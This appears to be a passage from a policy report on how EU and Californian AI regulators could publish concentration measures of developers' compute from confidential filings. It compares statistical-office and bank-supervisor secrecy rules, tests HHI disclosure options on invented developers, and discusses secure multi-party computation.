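An agency can also let outside researchers analyse confidential records in secure rooms. The Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, mostly at universities and Federal Reserve banks, do this for records on companies and people. The Census Bureau approves a proposed project only if it would also benefit the Bureau's own work. Researchers must pass a background check and swear to protect the data for life. If they break that oath, they face the same penalties as Bureau employees, up to five years in prison and a fine of $250,000. The records stay on the Bureau's computers, and a disclosure officer checks every result before it leaves the room.

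The EU has a similar system. Regulation 223/2009, its basic law on statistics, lets researchers use confidential data for scientific purposes. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, must first recognise their institution and then approve their project.

These centres will matter more as public tables lose detail. Jarosz and colleagues report worries about whether the centres can meet the extra demand and whether smaller institutions can afford to use them. The ban on noise doesn't apply to papers that outside researchers write there, if they state that the views are their own.

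A research room doesn't solve the problem of small numbers. An economist who studied six developers' filings there could calculate any measure, but publishing an exact HHI would reveal as much as if the regulator had published it. The room is still useful because the economist could test whether chips, users and training compute give similar results, check the regulator's arithmetic, and publish a conclusion such as "the leader's share rose in both years" without a figure.

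The economist would also remember six companies' secrets after leaving, which is a greater risk than remembering data on a few of 300,000 restaurants. Neither AI law provides for this kind of access. SB 53 limits reports on internal use to Cal OES staff who need to know, so California would probably have to amend the law first.

### Keeping statistics apart from enforcement

Companies give statistical offices information that they would not want regulators to see, because the law keeps it from them. In the United States, the main general law is the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA), which Congress passed in 2002 and re-enacted in 2018. If a federal agency collects data under a promise to use them only for statistics, it may not use them in identifiable form for anything else without the respondent's consent. The Act expressly rules out administrative,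 regulatory and law-enforcement purposes. An official who knowingly discloses the data can go to prison for up to five years.

The EU has the same rule. Under Article 20 of Regulation 223/2009, statistical offices may use confidential data obtained for European statistics only for statistical purposes, unless the respondent has clearly agreed to another use. Eurostat could not hand a company's survey answers to the AI Office for an investigation, even though both are part of the European Commission.

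In 1961 the Supreme Court ruled that Title 13 protected the confidentiality of census returns held by the Census Bureau, but not of the copies companies kept. The Federal Trade Commission had demanded the St. Regis Paper Company's copies for an antitrust investigation, and the company had refused. Business groups and the Bureau feared that the ruling would reduce the quality of future answers, and in 1962 Congress extended the protection to companies' own copies.

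Congress can also take protection away, as it did in 1942 under wartime powers. The historian Margo Anderson and the statistician William Seltzer later found that the Bureau had given the Secret Service the names and addresses of Japanese Americans in the Washington area. A company deciding how frankly to answer has to consider future laws as well as current ones.

AI filings, unlike census responses, are collected for regulation, so neither the AI Office nor Cal OES can promise a developer that its answers will be used only for statistics. But the rule against using statistical data for enforcement does not stop statistical offices from using data collected for enforcement. They routinely build figures from tax returns, which people file under threat of penalties, and the Economic Census fills gaps with tax records.

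One route to official figures on AI is for a regulator to pass existing filings to a statistical office. In the EU, Regulation 223/2009 gives statistical offices a right to use administrative records for European statistics, but a measure of AI chips would first need a place in the EU's statistical programme, and the transfer would have to comply with Article 78 of the AI Act. CIPSEA doesn't cover Cal OES, a state agency, so California would need its own arrangement.

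Alternatively, a statistical office could survey developers itself. It could ask every developer the same questions as of the same date, including questions about total chips or AI revenue that the AI Office would struggle to justify as strictly necessary for enforcement. Developers would have less reason to give misleading answers, because the office would promise to keep them confidential. But the statisticians would have to keep that promise even if the survey revealed that a company had trained a dangerous model without telling the AI Office. Some people would find this hard to accept in a field where the worst outcomes are catastrophic, and an exception for emergencies would weaken the promise that encouraged candid answers.

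## How bank supervisors publish statistics from confidential returns

Bank supervisors resemble the AI Office and Cal OES more than statistical offices do, because they collect data to police the companies that supply it and can penalise a bank for what its returns reveal. Even so, they publish totals from those returns every quarter, and anyone can look up how concentrated banking is in each EU country.

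### A written exception for aggregates

Article 53 of the EU's Capital Requirements Directive (2013/36) requires professional secrecy of supervisors and of the auditors and experts who work for them. They may disclose confidential information "only in summary or aggregate form, such that individual credit institutions cannot be identified". (A credit institution is, roughly, a bank.) The article makes exceptions for criminal cases and, in part, for failed banks. It also lets supervisors publish the results of stress tests, which estimate how a bank would cope with a severe recession.

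The AI Act has no such clause, although EU legislators knew it well. The anti-money-laundering directive, published less than a month before the AI Act, contains it (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024). *Guidelines on the provision of information in summary or collective form* (2016), from the European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that writes detailed rules for banks, explains a similar clause in the law on failing banks. This makes it more plausible that legislators left the clause out of the AI Act on purpose, though its drafters may not have been thinking about statistics.

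Article 143 of the same directive also requires supervisors to publish aggregate data on their national banking sector, as the National Bank of Romania notes on its website. This matters because an agency that is only permitted to publish statistics can always put other work first. *Principles for the assessment of confidentiality and professional secrecy* (2022), a set of criteria for judging national secrecy rules, excludes aggregates from the definition of confidential information.

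If Article 53 were copied into the AI Act, the word "identified" would still be a problem because the companies that build the largest models are well known. A clause for AI would have to protect each company's figure instead of its identity.

### The *Baumeister* judgment

Phoenix Kapitaldienst, a German investment firm that had run a Ponzi scheme, became insolvent in 2005. Ewald Baumeister, an investor who lost money, asked the German financial supervisor, BaFin, for documents from its file on the firm, including audit reports and correspondence. BaFin refused, and the dispute led to the Court of Justice of the European Union's 2018 judgment in *Baumeister*.

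The Court held that a supervisor's file is not confidential as a whole. Information in it is confidential only if it meets two conditions:

- it is not public
- disclosing it would be likely to harm whoever supplied it, a third party, or the working of the supervisory system

The supervisor has to apply this test when somebody asks for the information, however it classified the information when it arrived.

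The Court also held that business secrets normally lose their protection once they are at least five years old, because they are then considered historical. A company can keep an older secret protected by showing that it is still an essential part of the company's commercial position, or of a third party's. The five-year presumption doesn't apply to information that is confidential for other reasons, such as the supervisor's own methods and strategy. Stricter EU rules also take priority. For example, if a supervisor in another member state sent a document on condition that it stay secret, only that supervisor can release it.

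The judgment doesn't give anyone a right to see old files. Member states may keep a supervisor's entire file secret or open the parts that are not confidential. The judgment also interprets a directive on investment firms (2004/39) rather than Article 53, but the two secrecy clauses are so similar that a court would probably read them the same way. Three months later the Court dealt with Article 53 itself, in the case of Mr Buccioni, who wanted documents about a failed Italian bank to help him decide whether to sue (Court of Justice of the European Union, press release, 2018). The Court allowed supervisors to give even confidential information to someone in his position if he offers precise evidence that it is relevant to the claim.

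*Baumeister* creates more work for supervisors. BaFin's internal guide, *Informationsblatt 2 zur DA IFG* (2020), says staff normally have to assess each document separately, and suggests compiling an index of the file that marks which documents are confidential.

How much of this carries over to AI is uncertain. The Court relied partly on the wording of the 2004 directive, which protects "confidential information" rather than "information", whereas Article 78 of the AI Act covers "information and data" in general. The five-year presumption is more likely to carry over, because the Court took it from earlier competition case law and described the protection of business secrets as a general principle of EU law.

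If a developer told the AI Office in 2026 how much compute it had used to train a model, the figure would normally stop being a business secret after five years, in 2031. AI would have changed so much by then that the figure would reveal little about who was ahead. It would still be useful for checking how accurate outside estimates from 2026 were, and so how far to trust current ones. But the AI Office has to delete data it no longer needs, so it may not have the figure by then. An account of how a model escaped its monitoring could stay secret for longer than five years, because it would be kept secret mainly for security reasons.

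A developer's figure could also lose its protection sooner. The test applies at the time of the request, so the AI Office could conclude after two years that disclosure would no longer harm anyone. It would then have to show this without relying on the presumption.

### The European Central Bank's quarterly totals

The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the largest banks, which it calls significant institutions, in the EU's banking union. National authorities supervise the smaller ones. Every quarter the ECB publishes totals and ratios on assets, profits, capital, bad loans and funding, broken down by country and type of bank.

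The ECB's *Methodological note for the publication of aggregate Supervisory Banking Statistics* (2026) requires every figure to cover at least three banks, with no bank accounting for more than 85% of it. If a figure fails either condition, the ECB publishes a "C" in its place. The banks concerned can consent to publication, much like the farms and companies that grant waivers to statistical agencies.

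The minimum of three affects several countries. The table uses the numbers of significant banks from the ECB's *Supervisory Banking Statistics, Third quarter 2025* (2025), which gives a total of 111.

| Country | Significant banks | National total for significant banks, without consent |
|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria | 1 | Withheld |
| Cyprus | 1 | Withheld |
| Luxembourg | 2 | Withheld |
| Malta | 2 | Withheld |
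| Estonia | 3 | Allowed if no bank exceeds 85% |

The 85% limit is lenient. Suppose three banks have assets of 84, 15 and 1. The total passes, but the second bank can subtract its own 15 and conclude that the largest has at most 85, about 1% more than the true figure. The p% rule would withhold this total at any value of p that statistical offices normally use. The ECB can probably accept this risk because large banks already publish their total assets in their annual reports.

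Profits need a different test because they can be negative. If three banks report profits of 50, 40 and −80, the total is 10 and the first bank's profit is five times that. The ECB therefore ignores the minus signs when it tests for dominance. The largest figure is then 80 out of 170, or 47%, and the total passes the test.

When the ECB withholds a figure, it also withholds a second, arbitrarily chosen figure so that readers can't recover the first by subtraction. This method is cruder than the searches that statistical offices run on their tables. For the same reason, if the ECB withholds a country's total for significant banks, it also withholds the corresponding total for smaller banks, for all banks, or for both. This precaution became more important in July 2026, when the ECB began publishing totals for all banks alongside those for the two groups.

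Until the end of 2025, the ECB also grouped significant banks by their supervisory risk scores. Banks with the two best scores formed one group. The other group combined banks with worse scores and banks that had no score, perhaps because of a recent merger, so being in it didn't prove that a bank had scored badly. An AI regulator could publish statistics on security assessments the same way, though with six developers, one group would soon fall below the minimum of three.

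### National figures on concentration

The ECB publishes a separate annual series on concentration that gives the five largest banks' share of total assets and a Herfindahl index for each EU country. National central banks collect and compile the data, according to the ECB's *Data information* page. In the latest results, from the ECB's *EU structural financial indicators* (2026), the five largest banks' share at the end of 2025 ranged from 34.37% in the least concentrated country to 95.2% in the most concentrated, and the EU average was 69.33%.

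Publishing the Herfindahl index is fairly harmless where there are many banks. Austria's was 0.038 in 2025, according to DBnomics' copy of the ECB's *Banking structural statistical indicators*. Using the same algebra as before, an outsider can work out only that the largest Austrian bank has between about 4% and 20% of the country's banking assets.

Estonia is a better comparison for AI. It had 14 credit institutions at the end of 2025, six of them branches of foreign banks, according to the *Banking and credit* page of its financial supervisor, Finantsinspektsioon. NCB Capital Markets' *The Euro Zone's Fragmented Banking Industry* reports, from ECB data, that in Greece, Cyprus and the Baltic states the five largest institutions in each country held between 88% and 95% of banking assets in 2023.

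The combined share of the five largest companies reveals little about the largest one's share, even when the combined figure is high. If the top five of 14 banks have 95.2%, an outsider can tell only that the largest bank's share is between 19% and 93%. If there were only five AI developers, the combined figure would always be 100%, so an outsider would learn nothing from it about any developer's share.

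Estonia's bank supervisor publishes the largest bank's share of deposits, so readers don't have to infer it. Finantsinspektsioon (2025) reports that Swedbank had 40% of deposits at the end of 2024. Deposits totalled €32 billion, so Swedbank held about €12.8 billion. Its share alone puts the HHI for deposits at 1,600 or higher.

### Public and secret returns in the United States

American regulators collect public and confidential data on different forms. Bank holding companies with at least $100 billion in assets file the FR Y-14 reports, which the Federal Reserve uses for stress tests and keeps confidential. The reports include data on individual mortgages, credit-card accounts and larger loans to companies. A rival could use them to find out which customers a bank considers risky and what it charges them.

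The Federal Reserve publishes each named bank's projected losses and capital ratios from its annual stress tests. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia uses confidential returns to publish totals and percentiles for large banks' credit cards and mortgages. These figures describe consumer borrowing but don't show how the market is divided among the banks.

Holding companies with at least $3 billion in assets file the FR Y-9C every quarter. The form includes a balance sheet, an income statement and a breakdown of the company's loans, and anyone can download almost all of it under the company's name. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation also publishes an annual survey of the deposits at every branch of every bank it insures.

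Regulators use the branch survey to calculate the HHI when two banks want to merge. Suppose five banks have 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10% of the deposits in a city. The HHI is 2,250. If the two smallest merge, their combined share is 25%, and the HHI rises by 300 to 2,550. Under a screen that dates from 1995, regulators review a merger more closely if it raises the HHI by more than 200 points to above 1,800, so this merger would get a closer review.

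The merging banks, their competitors and local newspapers can all calculate the same HHI before the regulator announces anything, and they can dispute the inputs. For example, a bank may record online customers' deposits at its head office, which makes it look dominant in a city where it has few local customers. Critics could not catch this kind of error if the HHI were calculated from confidential figures.

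### The EBA's bank-by-bank figures

The EBA's transparency exercise similarly publishes figures, roughly once a year, on capital, profits, bad loans and government debt holdings for more than 100 named European banks. Most of the data come from the same supervisory returns as the ECB's totals. The ECB can therefore withhold a country's total as confidential, marking it "C" in its tables, while the EBA publishes figures for that country's only significant bank by name.

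Authorities accept this because of the reasoning behind Pillar 3, the part of the international banking standards that makes banks disclose their risks and finances so that investors can charge a reckless bank more for its funding. Poloni, an ECB statistician, calls this disclosure a public good in *The evolution of the supervisory reporting framework for the EU banking sector*. Pillar 3 rests on the assumption that naming the banks is useful, because an investor can't penalise a bank on the basis of an industry average.

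### What public measurement of bank concentration rests on

Very little of the evidence on bank concentration depends on disclosure control. The HHIs in American merger reviews don't use it, and the EBA's exercise gives figures for named banks. FRED's *5-Bank Asset Concentration for Portugal* shows that the five largest banks had 95.1% of commercial bank assets in 2021, a figure the World Bank calculated from a commercial database of individual banks' accounts. Epoch AI does much the same for chips, except that banks publish audited accounts and AI developers mostly don't publish chip counts.

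The calculation is easy when the banks' names are published. In Greece, the Hellenic Bank Association's *Branch Network Data and Number of Personnel of the HBA Members* lists 11 banks at the end of 2025.

| Bank | Branches | Share (%) | Employees | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piraeus Bank | 368 | 28.5 | 7,008 | 25.6 |
| National Bank of Greece | 305 | 23.6 | 6,506 | 23.8 |
| Eurobank | 266 | 20.6 | 6,031 | 22.1 |
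| Alpha Bank | 249 | 19.3 | 5,665 | 20.7 |
| CrediaBank | 66 | 5.1 | 1,196 | 4.4 |
| Six others | 37 | 2.9 | 945 | 3.5 |

The HHI is about 2,200 for branches and 2,160 for employees. No bank secrecy law applies to these figures, and a reader who distrusts one measure can check it against the other.

Disclosure control might have protected these figures if they had been secret. Suppose a regulator published only the exact HHI for branches and the top five's combined share of 97.1%, as the ECB does for assets. Piraeus Bank, knowing its own share and that it was the largest, could work out that the second-largest bank's share, which is actually 23.6%, was between about 21% and 28.5%. That range is uncomfortably narrow but still gives some protection, and rounding the HHI would widen it. A market of 11 banks with four of similar size is about as concentrated as the Bureau's beet sugar industry,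 whose HHI was also published.

Banking evidence is a poor test of whether statistics from confidential returns can measure a concentrated industry, because supervisors rarely have to rely on disclosure control to protect the size of a large bank. The ECB does apply it strictly to its totals for countries with one or two significant banks, and it leaves those totals blank.

Confidential returns help measure the part of the market outside the largest banks. Researchers can find the five largest banks' assets in annual reports, but to calculate market shares they need a total that includes hundreds of small banks and foreign branches, some of which publish less. A central bank already has those figures and can publish the total without much risk, since subtracting the large banks' public figures leaves only the combined figure for many small ones.

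In AI, by contrast, the small companies hardly affect the total and the large companies' figures are the confidential ones, so an exact total is much riskier to publish.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

The most obvious difference between banking and AI is the number of firms. The ECB's consolidated data for the end of 2025 covered 332 banking groups and 2,292 stand-alone banks, according to Kiprinform's *ECB data shows EU bank assets rose to €33.50 trillion* (2026). A supervisor that can't publish a figure for Malta can still publish one for the whole EU. AI developers compete worldwide, so a regulator can't protect individual firms' figures by publishing a total for a larger region.

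Banks also generally use the same definitions, set by international accounting standards and common EU reporting forms, though the ECB notes that some small and medium-sized banks apply national accounting rules. The ECB has still had to settle many details. If a bank's financial year ends in September, its December return covers only three months of profit, so the ECB multiplies the figure by four to compare it with other banks' full-year profits. It counts a banking group once, at the highest level of consolidation, and may revise figures for the previous four quarters when banks correct their returns.

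An AI regulator would have to make choices like these from the beginning, including how many older chips equal a new one, whether rented chips belong to the owner or the user, and whether to count chips sitting in a warehouse. These choices could change the ranking of companies, and each developer would prefer the definitions that suited it. Accountants settled similar arguments about banks, but they had a long time to do it and a strong reason to, because investors and depositors were losing money.

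Banks are also more used to disclosure than AI developers are. Congress first required national banks to publish summary balance sheets in the 1860s, and banks have since come to accept that outsiders may know how big they are. In return, they get benefits such as deposit insurance and loans from the central bank. An AI developer gets neither, and publishing its chip count would reveal a secret that its investors have paid for. However, because every bank publishes a balance sheet, none is put at a particular disadvantage. The same would be true of chip counts if every large developer had to publish them on the same day, although a company with a secret lead would still lose more than the others.

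Bank concentration also changes slowly. The EU average share of the five largest banks rose by less than one percentage point in 2025, from 68.61% (ECB, *EU structural financial indicators*, 2025) to 69.33%, so an annual figure published in June for the previous December is recent enough. By Epoch AI's estimates, the five largest owners' share of AI compute rose by eight points in about two years, and a developer can add a large data centre within months. Delaying a figure makes it safer to publish, but the same delay would make AI statistics much less useful to readers than it makes banking statistics.

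## Testing ways to publish a concentration measure for AI

Suppose a regulator knows the training-compute shares of the six invented developers: A has 40%, B 25%, C 15%, D 10%, E 6% and F 4%. CR3 is 80% and the HHI is 2,602. The regulator could publish the exact HHI, a less precise version or a concentration ratio. It could also wait several years before publishing, or publish only with the developers' permission.

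An option fails to protect the developers if any of them could use it to calculate an upper limit on a rival's share that is within 10% of the true share. This test applies the p% rule to shares, with p set to 10.

The option also has to be useful. Suppose A's share rises from 40% to 50% in a year and the other five shrink in proportion. The HHI rises to 3,196, and a good measure should show this soon afterwards.

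The table assumes that everyone knows there are six developers, that each developer knows its own share, and that B knows it is second.

| What the regulator publishes | Public's range for A | B's range for A | Shows A's rise to 50%? | 10% test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.7% to 100% | 25% to 75% | No | Not applicable |
| Exact HHI (2,602) | 27.9% to 44.6% | 32.1% to 41.1% | Yes | Fails |
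| HHI band (2,500 to 3,000) | 25% to 50% | 25% to 46.6% | Yes, moves up a band | Passes |
| "The HHI is not above 3,000" | 16.7% to 50% | 25% to 46.6% | Yes, the statement changes | Passes |
| CR4 (90%) | 22.5% to 75% | 25% to 55% | Barely, rises to 91.7% | Fails for E and F |
| Noisy HHI (2,858) | About 24% to 55% | About 25% to 52% | Probably | Passes |
| Exact HHI, five years late | As for exact HHI, but five years old | As for exact HHI, but five years old | Five years too late | Fails for the old figures |
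| Exact HHI, with consent | As for exact HHI, or nothing | As for exact HHI, or nothing | Only if consent continues | Waived |

### What each option reveals

The exact HHI shows the public how concentrated the group is, but it also lets B calculate an upper limit on A's share that is only 3% above the true share. Even if B didn't know its own rank, it could place A's share between 29% and 41%.

A band gives the public a less precise figure and raises B's ceiling to 46.6%, about 17% above the true figure. Readers would miss small changes. For example, if A rose only to 45%, the HHI would be 2,867, which is in the same band. The band would change when A reached about 47%.

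The protection depends on where the HHI falls within the band. Suppose A had 46% and the others had shrunk in proportion, so that the HHI was 2,928. B's upper limit for A's share would be 47.7%, within 4% of the true figure, and the band would fail the test. But B wouldn't know that the limit was so close, because as far as B could tell, A might have as little as 31%. If the regulator withheld the band in such cases, readers could guess from the omission that the HHI was near the top of a band. It would be better to judge a band by how wide a range of possible shares it leaves, and to fix the boundaries before seeing any data.

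A yes-or-no statement works like two very wide bands. It reveals less to the public than a narrower band, and after the HHI passes 3,000 it reveals nothing about further increases, even if A's share rises to 90%. B can still learn about A's share when the statement changes from "no" to "yes". In the example where A rises to 50%, B's share has fallen to 20.8%, and B can work out that A has at least 43.8%.

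CR4 protects A fairly well but fails the test because E and F can still work out each other's shares. CR3 would pass. Both ratios are poor at detecting changes among the largest firms. If A took ten percentage points from B, CR3 and CR4 would stay at 80% and 90%, although the HHI would rise to 3,102.

For the noisy HHI, the table uses the weaker form of differential privacy, which hides differences of about 10% in a company's size and has an average error of about 256 points. The table assumes that the noise made the published figure 256 points too high. The ranges cover 90% of possible errors. When A rises to 50%, the true HHI rises by 594 points, but the published figure has about an 11% chance of falling. A fall would embarrass the regulator and might mislead legislators just when concentration has risen.

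Delaying publication protects current figures well because the industry grows so quickly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025. At that pace, a five-year-old figure would be about a thousandth of the current one. EU law also normally presumes that a business secret loses its protection after five years.

But the delay would make the HHI useless as a warning. Central estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) and its data explorer put Anthropic's compute at about 54% of OpenAI's at the end of 2024 and 68% a year later. The estimates are uncertain, but they suggest that companies' relative positions can change a lot in a year. An old HHI would mainly help historians and people checking past estimates.

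The regulator could publish the exact HHI if A and B consented. B's consent is needed because A can work out that B has at most 27%, which is 8% above the true share. The regulator wouldn't need consent from the other four. But the developer whose growth is raising the HHI has the most reason to withdraw consent, and readers would probably notice if publication stopped just as A announced a huge data centre.

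### The same test with three developers

Three developers with shares of 50%, 30% and 20% have an HHI of 3,800. Before the regulator publishes anything, the second-largest developer can work out from its own share and rank that the largest has between 40% and 70%.

| What the regulator publishes | Second developer's range for the largest | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact HHI (3,800) | Exactly 50% | Fails |
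| HHI band (3,500 to 4,000) | 43.7% to 53.0% | Fails |
| "The HHI is not above 4,000" | 40% to 53.0% | Fails |
| "The HHI is not above 5,000" | 40% to 63.7% | Passes |
| CR4 (100%) | 40% to 70% | Safe but useless |
| Noisy HHI (4,024) | About 44% to 59% | Passes |
| Exact HHI, five years late | Exactly 50%, but five years old | Fails for the old figures |
| Exact HHI, with consent | Exactly 50% | Needs all three developers' permission |

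A 500-point band that was safe for six developers is too narrow for three. The statement about 5,000 is safe, but it wouldn't change until the largest developer's share reached about 66%, assuming the other two shrank in proportion. People worried about concentration would want to know well before then.

The noisy HHI also passes, with an average error of about 224 points. Publishing it every year would gradually weaken that protection, though.

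A regulator with only three developers therefore has few good options unless they permit publication. It could publish a very loose threshold statement now and the exact HHI much later.

### What outsiders already estimate

These tests assume that readers know little about the other developers, but Epoch AI publishes estimates for five of the largest by name. Its latest estimates, from September 2026, cover the end of 2025. The last column shows each central estimate as a share of the five developers' total.

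| Developer | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 | 10% |

The central estimates give an HHI of about 2,220. If each developer can fall anywhere in its 90% range, the HHI could be from about 2,060 to 2,810. The minimum HHI for five developers is 2,000, so the estimates can't show whether the five are nearly equal or one is well ahead. An official band of either 2,000 to 2,500 or 2,500 to 3,000 would help show which.

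These estimates only approximate the test's measure, because they cover all the compute that developers use. In 2025 OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between serving customers and research and development, which includes training. The estimates also leave out Chinese developers and, according to Epoch AI, probably more than half of the world's AI compute.

The evidence is stronger for OpenAI than for Anthropic. OpenAI disclosed its power capacity, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and a separate estimate based on its cloud spending gives nearly the same result. For Anthropic, the main source is a leaked memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, about three quarters of OpenAI's own capacity. Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips or rapid growth late in the year could explain the difference, but an estimate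 from a competitor could also be biased.

Estimates also depend on definitions. Epoch AI says that how it treats the compute cloud companies use to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models could change the estimates for the two developers by 10–25%.

An exact HHI reveals more about a firm's share when a rival also has outside estimates of other firms' shares. Suppose B can estimate the shares of D, E and F to within 10% each. With the exact HHI of 2,602, B can place A's share between 39.2% and 40.4%, compared with 32.1% to 41.1% without those estimates. With the same estimates but only the HHI band of 2,500 to 3,000, B could place A's share between 36.5% and 46.3%. The estimates weaken the band's protection, but B still can't estimate A's share closely.

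Something similar has already happened with Nvidia's customers. Nvidia disclosed that its four or five largest customers made up about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI combined this with analysts' estimates to work out how much each big cloud company had bought.

The same estimates weaken a developer's claim that publication would reveal a secret. Suppose the public estimate for A were as precise as the one for OpenAI, which ranges from 28% below the central figure to 25% above it. Readers who also knew the industry's total could already place A's share between about 29% and 50%. For B, the official band would only lower the ceiling from 50% to 47%, so A would struggle to show that the band had harmed it much.

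However, a public estimate doesn't automatically destroy a trade secret, because the legal test is whether the information itself is generally known or easy to get. Google DeepMind has a better claim than OpenAI because the range of public estimates for it is much wider, so a competitor would learn more from the exact number. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) acknowledges that developers rarely disclose exactly which chips they have, and that its estimation models involve some guesswork.

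### Calculating a total without collecting the figures

Developers may also worry about giving their figures to a regulator at all, since a hacker or a careless official could leak them. Secure multi-party computation lets several companies calculate a joint result without showing anyone their own figures.

The simplest version uses random numbers that cancel out. Suppose developers A, B and C have 400, 250 and 150 thousand chips and want to learn only the total. Counting in thousands, they agree to keep only the last three digits of every result, adding 1,000 if it is negative. Each developer privately sends each of the others a random number.

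| Sender | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 730 | 420 |
| B | 510 | – | 880 |
| C | 90 | 640 | – |

Each developer starts with its own figure, adds the random numbers it received and subtracts those it sent:

- A calculates 400 + 510 + 90 − 730 − 420 = −150, which becomes 850.
- B calculates 250 + 730 + 640 − 510 − 880 = 230.
- C calculates 150 + 420 + 880 − 90 − 640 = 720.

They publish 850, 230 and 720. These add up to 1,800, and the last three digits give the correct total, 800. The method works because every random number is added once and subtracted once. The published numbers are otherwise random, so nobody can learn more from them than from the total.

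*Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures* (Abbe, Khandani and Lo, 2011) demonstrated this method on the real-estate loans of Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo from 1986 to 2010. The masked numbers looked like noise but added up to the correct total in every quarter. The loan data were already public, so the demonstration showed that the arithmetic worked, but not that competing banks would agree to take part.

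The method can also produce an HHI, in two rounds. The developers first calculate the industry's total, so that each can work out its own share. They then add up their squared shares in the same way. But this simple version gives every developer both the exact total and the exact HHI, which together are riskier to reveal than the HHI alone. A more elaborate protocol could reveal only a band or a yes-or-no answer. Abbe and colleagues note that such protocols can in theory calculate any function, though some may need too much computing to be practical. The amount of computing shouldn't be a serious obstacle for six developers and one simple calculation.

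### Why encryption doesn't protect the result

Secure computation hides the inputs but doesn't limit what the result reveals. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020) calls the first kind of protection input privacy and the second, which secure computation lacks, output privacy. *A Formal Model for Secure Multiparty Computation* (2023) also explains that the method's guarantees don't apply to the disclosed output.

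If the three developers with 50%, 30% and 20% calculated their exact HHI this way, each could still use the quadratic formula to find its rivals' shares. Abbe and colleagues overstate their result when they say that their measures can't be "reverse-engineered" to reveal information about individual companies. Their proof shows only that the masked numbers reveal nothing beyond the total. Any one of their three banks could still subtract its own loans from the total to get the combined figure for the other two.

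Boston has used secure computation since 2015 to measure pay gaps. Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts Track, and Work to Close, Wage Gaps* describes how employers add huge random numbers to their payroll totals. They send the masked totals to the university and the random numbers to an independent third party. The third party adds up the random numbers and passes on only their sum, which the university subtracts from the sum of the masked totals to get the true total.

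The 2025 round covered 125,000 employees at 101 organisations that volunteered, according to Boston University's *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows* (2026). It found that women earned 88 cents for every dollar men earned. Before those results came out, Massachusetts had chosen the university to build a statewide platform for the wage reports that a new law requires larger employers to file. This is good evidence that cautious companies will trust the method, but the large number of employers makes these results much safer to publish than results for AI would be.

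Baccarini, Blanton and Zou (2022), in *Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output*, used entropy to measure how much the results of such a study reduce an attacker's uncertainty about someone's salary. With at least five participants besides the attacker and the target, publishing the average reduced this uncertainty by less than 5%. Limiting the reduction to 1% required 24 other participants.

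If B wants to learn A's figure, the six-developer example has only four other developers. The 5% result is also an average for people whose salaries come from the same distribution, so it would be a poor guide to the risk for a company much larger than the others.

Baccarini and colleagues also studied what happens when someone takes part twice with the same salary. If half of the other participants changed between rounds, the second round added about 30% to what the first had revealed. A group of AI developers couldn't change half its members each year, although their figures would change more quickly than salaries.

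Encryption also makes it harder to catch false answers. A developer could enter 200 instead of 400, and nobody would see the input. Abbe and colleagues expect inspections and penalties to deter this, as they do for ordinary returns, and say companies have less reason to lie when their figures stay private. That may be true of a bank, but an AI developer that fears regulation of concentrated industries still has a reason to understate its share. Developers could keep a signed record of what they entered, which an inspector could compare with their technical documentation.

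### Changes to the law

Both regulators need better data before the choice of statistic matters much. The AI Office can request training compute but must justify each request, and Cal OES has no power to demand it. Legislators could require every large developer to report its compute once a year, for the same date and with the same definitions.

| Option | Further change in the EU | Further change in California |
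|---|---|---|
| Band, threshold statement, CR3 or noisy HHI | Probably none, but an express exception for safe aggregates would remove the doubt | Authority to publish statistics on compute |
| Exact HHI after five years | Authority to keep the calculated HHI until its release | The same, with a release date |
| Exact HHI with consent | Probably none for publication | Authority to publish with consent |
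| Voluntary secure computation | None, if developers run it without using official filings | None, on the same condition |
| Compute figures for named developers | A duty to publish them | A duty to publish them |

CR4 is missing from the table because it would need at least seven developers. A duty to report compute isn't strictly necessary if developers volunteer the information, but one developer could then easily disrupt the figures.

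An EU exception could allow the AI Office to publish a statistic if no developer could combine it with public information to estimate a rival's figure to within a percentage set by legislators. The Office could apply this rule, and a court could check whether the Office had followed it.

Article 52(6) of the AI Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 52*, already requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. Models above 10^25 operations normally belong on the list, but the Commission can add smaller ones and exempt larger ones, so the list doesn't prove how much compute went into a particular model. Still, the requirement shows that EU legislators were willing to have the Commission name models that had passed a threshold.

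Gauci proposes giving companies 30 days to justify a claim of confidentiality by demonstrating a specific harm. He wants this to help regulators get information, but it could also work for publishing statistics. The AI Office could announce the band it plans to publish and give developers 30 days to show, with a calculation, how a rival could use it.

In California, the easiest place to publish a concentration measure is probably Cal OES's annual report on incidents. That report is due every January from 2027, with no end date, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The Legislature could add a section on compute to the report and keep the existing ban on information that would compromise a trade secret. It would also need to exempt the new compute filings from the public-records law, since SB 53 exempts only the kinds of filing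 it names.

### Who should hold the figures

The AI Office is the natural choice in the EU because it already deals with developers and can fine them for false answers. Developers may be more guarded with it for the same reason. It also has no tradition of publishing statistics, and its staff might put investigations first.

A statistical office, by contrast, knows how to check whether published tables would reveal a company's confidential data, and it can keep survey answers from enforcement authorities. California would need to find or create a state body with similar protections, and a survey of six companies might seem a low priority for an office that normally surveys thousands.

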